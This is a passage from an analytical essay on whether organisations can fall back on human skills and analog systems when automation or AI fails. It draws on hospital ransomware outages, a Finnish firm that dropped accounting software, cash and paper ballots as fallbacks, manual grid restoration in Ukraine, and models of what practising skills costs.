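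An earlier British study, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019), found less harm from an attack that disrupted English hospitals for about a week in May 2017. Infected hospital trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day than usual, with planned admissions down 9 per cent and emergency admissions down 4 per cent. Deaths did not rise, but they are a crude measure that would miss a delayed diagnosis. The disruption was also shorter and milder than most of those in the American study.

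When a cyberattack stops a hospital from treating patients, they have to go elsewhere. In May 2021 ransomware disabled Scripps Health, which runs hospitals in San Diego, for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) compared those four weeks with the four weeks before and after at two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Ambulance arrivals were 35 per cent higher during the attack than in the four weeks before. The typical wait grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360.

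Not all of that was due to the attack. The two departments had 6,114 visits before it, 7,039 during it and 6,704 after it. Visits were still nearly 10 per cent above the starting level after Scripps had recovered, perhaps because people were returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. Total visits were only 5 per cent higher during the attack than afterwards, though the extra patients may have been sicker. A later study of the same hospitals, *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals* (2024), found that among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, survival without serious brain damage fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent during the attack and then returned to 41 per cent. The study included very few such patients, so the true effect could be much smaller.

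None of these studies can separate the effects of lost skill from those of lost information. A doctor who writes good paper notes still cannot see last year's scan or a record of a drug allergy if both are stored only on a server that is down. To use their skills in an outage, staff also need a copy of the essential data that they can read without the main system.

### Why manual work lasts for days

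In most of these cases, people could do the essential work by hand at first. PwC found that the HSE's workarounds were mainly designed for the failure of one system and proved "time limited". Workarounds elsewhere were time limited for similar reasons.

Returning to manual work took extra effort from staff. People will work double shifts and sleep at work when they expect the crisis to end. According to BloombergQuint, the man running the paper system at one Hydro plant lived there for the first week. HSE staff were already tired from more than a year of Covid-19 when their outage began, and the review warned that such stress leads to burnout and clinical errors.

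Hydro, like the Mississippi hospital, also relied partly on people who had learned the manual method when it was normal practice. Either organisation might therefore cope worse with an identical outage ten years later, even if it buys more forms.

An outage also creates work for later. Irish staff gave some patients temporary record numbers, kept notes on paper and personal phones, and shared information over WhatsApp. Once the systems returned, staff had to match each temporary record with the right patient, remove duplicates and type in the rest. Some hospitals hired extra people for this, and the work was still going on in December 2021, nearly three months after the last major restorations.

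A backlog of paper notes can easily outlast the outage that caused it. If a hospital keeps paper records for four weeks, and its clerks can then enter a quarter of a day's old notes each day on top of their current work, they need 16 weeks to catch up. Meanwhile, doctors must look for a patient's history in two places.

Billing may be the most dangerous task to postpone, because an organisation can keep working without it until its money runs out. St. Margaret's Health, a hospital group in Illinois, could not submit insurance claims for months after a ransomware attack in 2021. When its hospitals closed in June 2023, it named the attack as one of the causes.

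### A firm that removed its software for good

All of these organisations were waiting for a system to come back, but *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that was not. AccComp (a pseudonym) was a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that did accounting work for clients. For over a decade it had used a specialised program, FixSyst (also a pseudonym), to account for fixed assets such as machinery and equipment. In 2015 its managers replaced both FixSyst and the general accounting system with a single package that did not automate fixed-asset accounting.

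Accounting for depreciation, which means spreading the cost of a purchase over several years, can be difficult because Finnish rules allow a company to record a different amount in its accounts from the one it deducts for tax. For example, if a company buys a machine for €10,000 and charges €2,500 in its accounts this year but deducts only €1,500 for tax, it can deduct the other €1,000 in a later tax return. The company has to record each difference and carry it forward on the right forms, and the tax office offers little practical advice on how to do this. If nobody reconciles the two sets of figures, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

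An accountant entered an asset's details into FixSyst, which calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. It even predicted questions that the tax office might ask. The accountants trusted it because neither auditors nor tax officials complained, and they rarely opened the built-in guide that explained its logic. They attended seminars on changes in tax law but felt that the changes concerned the software more than themselves, since its maker would build them in.

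When managers planned the move, the accountants could not say what the new system needed to do, partly because they did not know everything that FixSyst did. One function, which allocated depreciation differences to the assets, was described to managers as a luxury feature, and they left it out. According to the study, nobody did this allocation for two years, although one accountant remembered noticing the omission after about a year. The error was discovered when figures in the balance sheet did not match.

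AccComp's accountants had a working system in front of them and did not know that a step was missing, whereas a nurse whose screen goes dark in an outage knows at once that she has lost her charts. An organisation that withdraws software therefore needs a list of everything the software does, compiled while the system is still running and at least one person understands the work.

One of the two accountants who did this work had handled fixed assets before FixSyst and had lost much of the skill. The other had started with FixSyst and never learned to do the work by hand, a case of never-skilling. Both became able to do it by studying the regulations, attending chamber of commerce courses and working out problems with colleagues. The team also wrote manuals that later helped to train new staff. They copied FixSyst's tax form into a spreadsheet and used the old installation to look up past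 figures, which they compared with their new calculations. For the hardest cases, AccComp hired FixSyst's maker as a consultant. The work now took up most of the first accountant's time, which she disliked.

The decision frustrated the accounting manager, but he saw a benefit in his staff now understanding the figures and being able to notice software errors. He still thought the firm should automate, because manual work on fixed assets consumed almost the whole profit margin. An organisation can therefore regain a skill but be unable to afford to keep using it.

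AccComp's recovery depended on the old software and its maker still being available and trustworthy. A company that withdraws an AI system because it suspects the system gives false answers could not safely check its own work against the system's past output, or ask the supplier to handle difficult cases. It would need people elsewhere who had kept the skill, or records from before it adopted the system.

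The evidence is thin, since only three people at AccComp had used both systems, and the researchers interviewed them a year or more after the change. Nobody had tested the accountants' skill before FixSyst arrived. Some of the disruption probably came from poor planning and a weak replacement system. But a larger group that included the same four researchers reached a compatible conclusion in a later case study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They argue that reliance on automation makes workers and organisations complacent. People then pay less attention to what the system is doing, to their own competence and to whether the results are right, and workers and managers may not notice that skills are being lost.

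### Why outages say little about permanent reversal

The longer outages, like the Mississippi hospital's nine days on paper, are weak evidence of how organisations would cope with a lasting withdrawal of their systems. Organisations that expected their systems back had no reason to rebuild training, recruit for manual jobs or raise prices to cover the extra labour. Hydro was at 85 per cent after five weeks, while it was also repairing its computers, so that figure doesn't show how much it would produce by hand after two years.

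The published cases are also a selected group, because an organisation that copes well has reason to publicise it, as Hydro did, while a small firm that fails may leave no review. Much of the help came from organisations that the attacks had not reached. San Diego's other hospitals took ambulances, private Irish centres treated cancer patients, and AccComp could call its old supplier. If a whole industry had to give up the same AI model at once, the organisations that might have helped would be in the same difficulty, as Brussels Airport's airlines were.

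Outages can also make reversal look harder than it would be if planned. They come without warning and often make the data inaccessible along with the software. An organisation that chooses to withdraw a system can print the forms, train people for months and run both methods side by side until the results agree. Few researchers have studied what happens after such a withdrawal. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the human ability it displaced, but he cites the study of AccComp for this. He also discusses an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because of gender bias, and notes that no verified account shows how recruiters' judgement fared afterwards. Withdrawals of AI services may eventually provide better evidence.

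## Do cash, paper ballots and other analog systems work as fallbacks?

The health services that coped best in the Irish cyberattack had still been using paper records every day, so their staff knew the forms and could still get them. The US Naval Academy, by contrast, had kept its sextants but needed another school's help to teach celestial navigation again.

An analog system put into storage keeps its equipment and materials but loses the people, suppliers and habits that continuous use maintains. Anyone who needs the system then has to replace them in a hurry. Several governments now count on cash and paper ballots as fallbacks, and they have had to decide how much ordinary use is enough to keep them working.

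### What cash needs

A banknote works without electricity, but cash payments also depend on people and services. Customers need somewhere to withdraw money. Shops need a till with change, a cashier who accepts cash and somewhere to deposit their takings. Someone also has to transport the notes and coins. In Sweden, the central bank, the Riksbank, issues and redeems cash, and private firms do most of the work in between. The main ones are Bankomat, a cash-machine company that the banks own jointly, and Loomis, which for several years was the only firm transporting cash.

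Swedes have largely stopped using this chain. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, the share of people who paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from 40 per cent in 2010 to 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025. About one in three of those who had wanted to pay cash had met a shop that refused. The Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that shops were generally free to refuse because freedom of contract outweighed the status of notes and coins as legal tender.

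Sweden's cash system partly failed in mid-2025 because of an ordinary change of contractor, at a time when nobody needed it as a fallback. Bankomat took over cash transport from Loomis, and at times between May and September up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service. Some counties had only one or a few still running. The Riksbank reports that the banks still met their legal duty on cash withdrawals, though in July the supervising agency found too few places for businesses to deposit their takings. The withdrawal rule requires that 99.7 per cent of people live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. The banks could count ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41 per cent of withdrawal points that December, although only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the shop thinks it has enough in the till. Because the rule covers only distance, not volume,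 the banks could remove 838 machines from the three largest cities and still comply, by the supervising agency's calculation.

### Laws to keep cash in use

Sweden now treats cash as part of its preparedness for crisis and war. The law *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 and requires grocery shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash, including up to 25 coins, for payments of up to about SEK 5,900 (a tenth of the index-linked price base amount). A shop is exempt if handling cash would make it unsafe or too expensive to stay open, and it may refuse a single cash payment if it has an acceptable reason.

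The law will probably change little for now, because the Swedish Government found that an overwhelming majority of the shops it covers already took cash. It is meant to prevent a further decline. The new duties for banks may matter more. According to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, banks must offer businesses suitable services for getting change and depositing takings. Shops that wanted to take cash could have trouble handling it, because ordinary cash machines dispense no coins or small notes, and deposit machines accept no coins and have low daily limits. The Riksbank also wanted the law to require staffed petrol stations to accept cash, since essential transport needs fuel in a crisis, but the law leaves them out.

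Norway strengthened its right to pay in cash on 1 October 2024. Consumers could already pay in legal tender in principle, but Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash* called the scope of the rule "disputed and unclarified", and the central bank wanted to stop shops from using standard terms to avoid it. Businesses must now offer consumers the option of cash wherever they regularly sell to them and accept other forms of payment on the premises, according to the wording quoted in *Norway's bold break from a cashless future* by Cash Matters, a campaign for cash. The right covers purchases of up to NOK 20,000. The government's stated reason is fairness to people who are uncomfortable with digital payment, according to Life in Norway's *Norway Strengthens Right to Pay in Cash*.

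The right to pay in cash has not made cash more popular. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) puts its share of payments in shops at around 3 per cent since 2020. Customers can also withdraw cash at the tills of about 1,450 grocery shops, and Norges Bank's *Retail Payment Services 2025* reports that in 2025 they made more withdrawals in shops than at cash machines for the first time. The number of machines fell from 1,129 to 1,028 in a year. But the in-store service requires a card from the Norwegian card system BankAxept, and it stops working when payment terminals switch to BankAxept's offline backup. A communications failure that made people need cash would therefore also stop them from withdrawing it in shops, one of the main places to get it.

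Norges Bank keeps the 1,000-krone note, Norway's largest, in reserve. Banks can no longer order it, but it remains valid, and the central bank could issue more in a serious emergency, when it might have to move large sums over long distances. This should work because the note needs nothing beyond what is already in place for ordinary cash, so a cashier who takes 500-krone notes every week can take it too.

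### Cash at home and the Iberian blackout

Central banks also ask households to hold some cash. In March 2026 the Riksbank suggested about SEK 1,000 per adult in mixed denominations, which Computer Weekly reported should cover a week of essential purchases. It also suggested having cards from different networks and a mobile payment service. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a European Central Bank staff article, reports that the Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities suggest about €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for 72 hours. In a Norwegian survey in late 2025, 42 per cent of people said they had set cash aside for emergencies, typically about NOK 2,000.

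The blackout of 28 April 2025 tested analog fallbacks in a region of more than 50 million people. The power grid of Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe shortly after noon, and some areas had no electricity for about 22 hours. Many card terminals, cash machines and phone payment services stopped working for hours. Faella and Zamora-Pérez cite bank estimates that card spending in shops fell by 41 to 42 per cent in the affected areas. If that figure covers the whole day, including the normal morning, shops probably lost well over half of their usual card sales after the power went out.

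During the blackout, many people could spend only the cash they already had. In an earlier ECB survey, 39 per cent of Spaniards said they kept some at home as a precaution. Withdrawals collapsed in the blackout area because cash machines were off, then rose far above normal the next day as people restocked. They also jumped on the Balearic and Canary Islands, which never lost power.

Nobody measured how much people spent in cash that afternoon, so we can only infer its contribution from these patterns. Spanish consumption fell by an estimated 34 per cent on the day, which suggests that cash replaced only part of the lost card sales. Many purchases could also wait, and a shop with no light or working till may close even if its customers have cash.

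Sweden or Norway might do worse than Spain in the same blackout. Cash is still the most common way to pay in euro area shops, so a Spanish shop is likely to have change and a cashier used to giving it. In Norway, only a few in every hundred shop sales are in cash. Norges Bank advises shops to keep change for both their normal and backup tills, make sure the backup tills accept cash, consider emergency power and rehearse their plans regularly. Rehearsals would give staff the practice with cash that daily sales no longer provide.

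A household reserve also works only once. After people spend it, transport firms and cash machines have to get the notes from shops' tills back to the public. A week-long outage would therefore test the whole chain, perhaps during a surge in demand. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Finland issued banknotes about 36 per cent faster than expected for a month, although most of these countries rely heavily on digital payment. Faella and Zamora-Pérez compare cash to a "spare tire" for the payment system. The comparison suits notes in a drawer, which can sit unused for years, but not cash transport firms, which need paying customers every week.

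### What cash costs and who pays

Norges Bank's *Costs in the Norwegian payment system 2020* gives the most detailed figures, counting the labour and equipment that everyone involved uses, including customers' time at the till. The average cash payment cost society NOK 19.2, and the average card payment NOK 4.8.

| Who bore the cost of cash | NOK million, 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and other businesses | 1,056 | 42% |
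| Subcontractors such as cash transport firms | 650 | 26% |
| Banks | 514 | 20% |
| Households (time) | 197 | 8% |
| Norges Bank | 119 | 5% |

If Norwegians had made all 132 million cash payments by card, at the average cost of a card payment, they would have saved about NOK 1.9 billion, or some NOK 350 per resident. That is roughly what it costs to keep cash available as an alternative for a year. The estimate is uncertain because most cash payments are not recorded, and the survey leaves out the benefits. Rösl and Seitz (2026), in *Affordability of Cash*, discuss how hard such costs are to measure and argue that consumers should be at the centre of the analysis.

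Cash costs more per payment as people use it less, because cash machines, vans and vaults cost much the same whether they are busy or idle. Between 2013 and 2020, the number of cash payments in Norway halved and banks' cost per cash machine withdrawal tripled. An older ECB study, done when cash was the most common way to pay, found it the cheapest, at €0.42 a payment against €0.70 for a debit card (Finextra's *ECB explores the social costs of payments*). That study left out households' time, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Norwegian ones, but high fixed costs would help explain why cash is no longer the cheapest.

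A shop that refuses cash saves its own share of these costs, but everyone bears the loss of the fallback. Sweden deals with this by requiring six banks to provide the cash services. The government expects the banks' costs to rise only slightly but gave no estimate, and several agencies criticised it for that.

### Why voters need paper

Paper ballots are a fallback against software that fails without anyone noticing. If a voting machine stores votes only in its memory, a recount repeats whatever the software recorded. Officials can check the machine's total against a count of the paper when each voter has marked or checked a paper ballot. In 2006, the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

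The Netherlands gave up electronic voting machines because they produced no paper ballots. By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used the machines, most of them made by Nedap. That October a campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with brief access to a Nedap machine could replace its program, and that its radio emissions could reveal votes from a distance. In 2008 the government returned to paper ballots and red pencils, which the Dutch still use. It is one of the few cases of a whole country permanently taking back a task it had delegated to machines. The return was probably easier because the machines had been in wide use for less than a generation, so many voters and poll workers would have remembered paper, and because marking a ballot takes very little skill.

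In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of Nedap voting machines in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional. It held that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. The court let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted, and it did not rule out electronic voting that meets this requirement.

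In the United States, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, estimated that about 98 per cent of votes in November 2024 would have a paper record. Chris Krebs, the former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, gave figures of 95 per cent for 2020 and 82 per cent for 2016. Louisiana is the main exception. But some of these paper ballots are printed by machines after voters choose on a screen, and they are evidence of voters' choices only if voters read them. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock polling place where the machines changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only about 7 per cent of voters told a poll worker.

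### Checking a result with a few hundred ballots

Officials don't need to recount every ballot to check an election result. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, draws paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or every ballot has been counted by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner, so with a limit of 5 per cent, the audit will correct a wrong result at least 95 times in 100.

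*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes one version, in which officials keep a running score. Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 55 per cent to 45 among 100,000 ballots. The score starts at 1. Each sampled ballot for Ana multiplies it by 1.1 (her reported share divided by one half), and each one for Ben multiplies it by 0.9. The audit stops when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 per cent. If a sample of 600 contains 330 votes for Ana, the score is 1.1 to the power of 330 times 0.9 to the power of 270, or 20.2, and officials can confirm her win. If it contains only 320, the score is 2.7 and they must keep drawing ballots.

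The limit holds because the score rarely reaches 20 when the machines are wrong. If the two candidates had really tied, each draw would be equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so on average it would stay at 1. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Ben had really won, the chance would be even smaller.

A second method checks fewer ballots but requires the scanner to record how it read each one. Officials compare randomly chosen ballots with those records. For Ana's lead of 10,000 to be false, the scanner must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5 per cent. A random sample of 59 ballots would miss errors that common less than 5 per cent of the time, so 59 matches in a row are enough.

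| Reported lead | Ballots needed on average, running score | Ballots needed if all match the scanner's records |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 150 | 29 |
| 10 points | about 610 | 59 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 598 |

Colorado has run statewide risk-limiting audits, which check machine results against a random sample of paper ballots, since 2017. In 2020 Georgia audited its presidential contest, where Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point. Confirming so narrow a lead would have required a sample of roughly a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand within about a week. The hand count differed from the machine count by about 0.1 per cent in total votes and about 0.01 percentage points in Biden's lead. It also found several thousand ballots that counties had left out of their original totals.

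An audit can't confirm the result if someone could have added or removed paper ballots in storage, so officials must also track who had custody of the ballots. A risk-limiting audit may also conflict with the German court's test, because few voters could explain why a score of 20 is enough, even though anyone can watch the draw.

### Counting everything by hand

The evidence mostly suggests that scanners count ballots more accurately than people do, though some American campaigners want every ballot counted by hand. In *Learning from Recounts* (2018), Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues studied two statewide recounts in Wisconsin and found that first counts by scanner were, on average, more accurate than first counts by hand. Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012) had groups of people count ballots in a laboratory using real audit procedures, and found error rates of up to 2 per cent. People miscount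 because they get tired and bored.

Mohave County, Arizona, tested hand counting in 2023 before deciding whether to switch from machines. Staff took about three minutes per ballot and made 46 errors in counting 850 ballots. At that speed, a team of seven would need 657 eight-hour days to count the roughly 105,000 ballots cast there in 2020. The county put the cost at more than $1.1 million and kept its machines.

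Much of the burden of hand counting comes from the length of American ballots. The Mohave test ballots had 36 contests each. Staff spent about five seconds on each contest and made 46 errors in 30,600 contests, or 0.15 per cent. At five seconds per contest, one team could count a single contest on 105,000 ballots in about 18 working days, and ten teams could do it in two. Countries that vote on one or two questions at a time, as Britain and Germany usually do, count by hand overnight. They also keep the skill in continuous use, whereas well under 1 per cent of American voters live in places that count by hand.

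Most American counties still use paper ballots but no longer practise large-scale hand counting. If their scanners fail on election night, they can usually wait for a repair or borrow scanners from a neighbouring county, because the ballots still exist. A fallback that can start a few days later needs much less practice than one that people need within hours.

### Closing the switches by hand

On 23 December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect lines, at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices that relayed commands to the substations and jammed a telephone hotline with calls. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours.

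The crews restored power long before engineers could repair the control systems. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully operational more than two months after the attack, and that workers had to operate the breakers manually. A year after the first attack, another cut power to part of Kyiv, and operators restored it by hand in a little over an hour. Remote control had been added to equipment that crews could already operate on site, so the manual method probably never fell out of use.

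Manual operation may be harder on newer grids. Zetter noted that many American control systems have no manual backup, and most of the companies in FERC's study had never practiced a restart without remote control. In older substations, copper wires run from each breaker to a panel where a person can turn a switch and read a meter. Newer designs send commands and measurements over a digital network. A crew can usually still work the breaker at its own cabinet, but if the network is down, they may not have the voltage readings they need to judge whether closing it is safe.

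The spread of small generators makes manual operation harder because crews have more sites to visit. In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar sites. The sites kept generating, but the grid company could no longer monitor or control them remotely. If a region had 400 such sites and a crew could visit eight in a shift, checking them all once would take 50 crew-shifts, and crews would have to return whenever the load changed. Crews also can't run a solar farm's inverter by hand, because it converts the farm's output to match the grid many times a second. They can only switch it off or leave it running.

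## What does preserved competence cost, and why do programmes lapse?

Ukraine's crews could close breakers by hand partly because their ordinary work probably still required it. Once a machine fully takes over a task, an employer has to pay for every hour of practice, and most of the benefit comes only if people have to do without the machine.

### What an organisation pays for

Training time is the easiest cost to count. American nuclear plants usually rotate their control-room crews so that each spends about one week in five or six in training, which means employing a fifth to a quarter more operators than it takes to run the plant. Few employers provide nearly this much training without pressure from a regulator.

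Extra staff can cost more than training. If the hospital network in the earlier example cut its readers on duty from 60 to 34, it would be 16 short of the 50 it needs to cover urgent scans without the AI. To keep that fallback, it would have to employ 16 readers it did not need while the AI was working.

Practice also causes mistakes that the machine would have prevented. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. If a programme that screens 100,000 women did not use the AI for a tenth of them, it would miss about 14 more cancers. It could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists read those mammograms unaided and then run the AI as a check, but it would still have to pay for the extra reading time.

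Duplicate equipment costs money to run even when nobody uses it. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft could use instead of GPS, and expected to save about $190 million over five years. In 2018 Congress called for a new land-based backup by 2020, but the deadline passed without one.

The remaining cost is output forgone, because people working unaided produce less than they would with the machine. It grows as the machine improves.

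### When does practice pay for itself?

Suppose a firm's staff each produce one unit of work a day unaided, at full skill, and three with AI. If they spend 10 per cent of their time unaided, average output falls from 3 units to 2.8, a loss of 6.7 per cent.

Suppose the firm has to withdraw the AI for three months. Staff who kept practising produce one unit a day, while those who stopped have lost half their skill and produce half a unit. Practice therefore saves half a unit a day for a quarter of the year, or 4.2 per cent of the firm's normal annual output.

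Practice would lose the firm more output than it saved even if the AI were certain to be withdrawn every year. If the firm practised only in the nine months when the AI was running, it would lose 5 per cent of a year's output to save 4.2 per cent. If the yearly chance of a withdrawal is 5 per cent, the expected saving is only 0.21 per cent, and work lost during a withdrawal would have to be worth about 32 times as much as ordinary work to justify practising all year.

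The general formula for this break-even value, v, is

v = e(m − 1) / (p × L × g)

e is the share of time spent unaided, m is the factor by which the AI multiplies people's output, p is the yearly chance of a withdrawal, L is its length in years, and g is the share of full skill that practice saves. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value lost work must have, relative to ordinary work |
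|---|---|
| None (e = 0.1, m = 3, p = 0.05, L = 0.25, g = 0.5) | 32 times |
| AI raises output by only a fifth | 3.2 times |
| AI raises output tenfold | 144 times |
| Withdrawal lasts a year | 8 times |
| Yearly chance of withdrawal is 1 per cent | 160 times |
| Staff need to spend half their time unaided | 160 times |

The last row matters because nobody knows whether 10 per cent is enough to maintain a skill, and the models discussed earlier require much more. The calculation also leaves out the extra AI mistakes that practised staff would probably catch on ordinary days, which would make practice more valuable, and the skill that unpractised staff would regain during the three months, which would make it less valuable.

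A marketing agency has little reason to keep its writers in practice for an outage, because it can't expect clients to pay 32 times the normal rate for copy. For electricity, British planners have valued a megawatt-hour that customers go without at about £17,000, roughly 200 times a typical wholesale price, so preparing for a blackout can be well worth the money to society. But customers bear most of that loss, so practice may still be a waste of money for the electricity company itself. This is a good reason for regulators to require it, as they do for nuclear operators.

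### Whom would a firm keep in practice?

A firm that pays for practice has to decide which workers get it. Singh and colleagues, whose formula Bauer used to calculate his engagement shares, modelled this decision. In their model, involving a worker in a task that the AI does better lowers output now but increases what she can do later if the AI fails.

When workers cannot leave, the firm involves its least-skilled people most. They learn more from each hour of involvement because they are furthest behind the AI. Skilled workers also command higher wages, which the firm must pay later. The firm builds skill only to the level needed to stand in for the AI, so it gives its strongest workers no practice and lets their skill erode. It could end up with many adequate stand-ins but few experts who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault or train others.

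The firm also cuts practice when it expects the AI to fail less often. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect the amount of practice, because the firm needs its workers' skill only when the AI is down.

The pattern can reverse when workers can move between firms. Singh and colleagues assume that two rival firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they can compete for staff only by offering jobs that build skill. Each firm then has a reason to involve its strongest workers, those just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and added skill raises their future wages most. In this case, a more capable AI increases involvement, because people learn more from a system that is further ahead of them.

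Mobility can also discourage a firm from paying for practice. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, the firm gains few recruits by offering practice and still loses trained people to its rival. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument in 1962 about general training, which workers can take to any employer. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two identical firms split, with one involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The second firm earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it draws on skill that its rival paid for. The example assumes an AI that fails 72 per cent of the time at first and 48 per cent later, so it shows that free-riding is possible, not that it is common.

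### Why informed managers let skill fade

Managers may let skill fade even when they know exactly what will happen. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who chooses what share of a worker's job to do with AI. The worker's skill drifts towards a level that depends on that share, so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. Output rises at once but skill fades slowly, so a manager who cares more about the near future uses more AI.

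In one comparison, a manager who expects to stay three years chooses to use AI for 26 per cent of the work, while a worker who plans a ten-year career would have chosen 14 per cent. The worker's skill ends at 75 per cent of her potential under the manager's choice and 86 per cent under her own choice.

Solving their equations with the same values shows why the manager is content. Output jumps by about 24 per cent when the AI arrives, then falls back to its old level between four and five years later, when the manager has probably moved on. It settles about 6 per cent below where it started. A worker who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and cares only about output still comes out slightly ahead, because the gains came first. Caosun and Aral use "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker would have been better off if the firm had never adopted AI. That requires a wider gap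 in patience, or a worker who values her skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to change jobs.

In their model, some workforces also split in two. If a tool helps novices much more than experts, novices use it heavily, lose skill and then depend on it more, while experts barely use it and keep improving. In one example, people who start below a third of their potential lose the skill completely, while those who start above that point reach their full potential. If the manager is slightly less patient, the dividing line rises.

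If AI use stops, the worker recovers half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years at the model's assumed learning rate. The model's values are illustrative, not estimated from a workplace. It also assumes that using AI never builds skill, which the evidence on trainee endoscopists gives some reason to doubt.

### Could insurance show who has kept the skill?

Clients might pay for preserved skill if they could recognise it, but a fluent report written with AI shows little about the skill of the person who signed it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) proposes that firms prove their competence by promising compensation when an AI error gets past their staff.

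The promise works as a signal because it costs a competent firm less. In Bauer's example the AI fails on 25 per cent of jobs, and clients can prove 60 per cent of the failures that staff miss. Practised staff catch 84 per cent of failures and unpractised staff 17 per cent. A promise to pay €1,000 for each proven failure therefore costs the practised firm about €24 a job and the unpractised one about €124. If the promised payment is large enough, the unpractised firm loses money by copying it.

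The client must also be able to collect, so a small firm may need an insurer behind it. If the insurer charges every firm the same rate, the insured part of the promise costs good and bad firms the same, and that part no longer tells clients anything. Bauer shows that the range of jobs over which a promise can separate the two depends on the firm's own capital plus whatever part of the insurer's capital comes with an audit of staff skill. With 1.2 units of capital from the firm and 1.8 from the insurer, the effective total is 1.2 if the insurer never audits and 3.45 if its audits are perfect. (The second figure exceeds 3 because premiums include a 25 per cent mark-up, which also falls more heavily on the unpractised firm.)

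In the model, an insurer acting alone would not audit firms' competence. Audits cost money, and they would stop the insurer from overcharging competent firms, as it does when it charges every firm the same premium. Clients or regulators would therefore have to demand the audits or pay for them. Insurance also weakens a firm's reason to preserve skill, because the firm bears less of the cost when its staff miss an error.

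These figures are illustrative too, and Bauer offers no data from insurers. He may be too pessimistic about audits, since insurers of privately flown business jets often require the pilot to complete simulator training every year. But those insurers can rely on an established test, and few professions have one for unaided skill.

### The case for letting some skills go

In Caosun and Aral's model, complete delegation can also leave a firm permanently better off. This happens when the AI alone produces more than the worker could at full skill, as in their examples of data entry and templated letters. The worker's skill falls to zero, but output stays above its old level. This result depends on measuring only output and assuming that the AI remains available. Both are reasonable simplifications for work that can wait or that another supplier could do.

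Using a tool doesn't always erode ability either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Generative AI may not have the same effect, for the reasons Osano gives.

The strongest reason to abandon a skill is that practice time is limited. An hour a nurse spends practising paper charting is time taken from practising chest compressions, a skill that fades within months and that every ward needs. An organisation that tries to preserve every skill will probably practise each one too rarely to keep any of them.

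Abandoning a skill is risky if the organisation assumes it can easily go back to using it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers, gain skill through practice and lose it by relying on AI. If AI becomes cheap for a while, they can remain dependent on it even after the price returns to its original level, because they have lost the skill that made working without it worthwhile. A firm should therefore ask whether it would still want to delegate at a much higher price.

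An organisation can also drop the practice and keep what someone would need to relearn the task, such as written procedures, old equipment and past cases with known answers. The US nuclear weapons programme did not do this with Fogbank, a classified material that it stopped making in 1989. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problems had added $69 million to the cost of refurbishing a type of warhead and delayed the work by at least a year.

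### How often do programmes decay?

The table collects lapses from the fields covered so far, with Fogbank added. Some were planned and others happened without anyone deciding on them.

| Field | What lapsed | For how long | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Academy | Teaching star navigation | 9 years with no lessons | A Navy decision, with help from a civilian academy |
| US Navy ships | Daily star sights, required since 2015 | Fewer than half of the navigators asked had done a full day's work | A newer order for ocean crossings, with unknown results |
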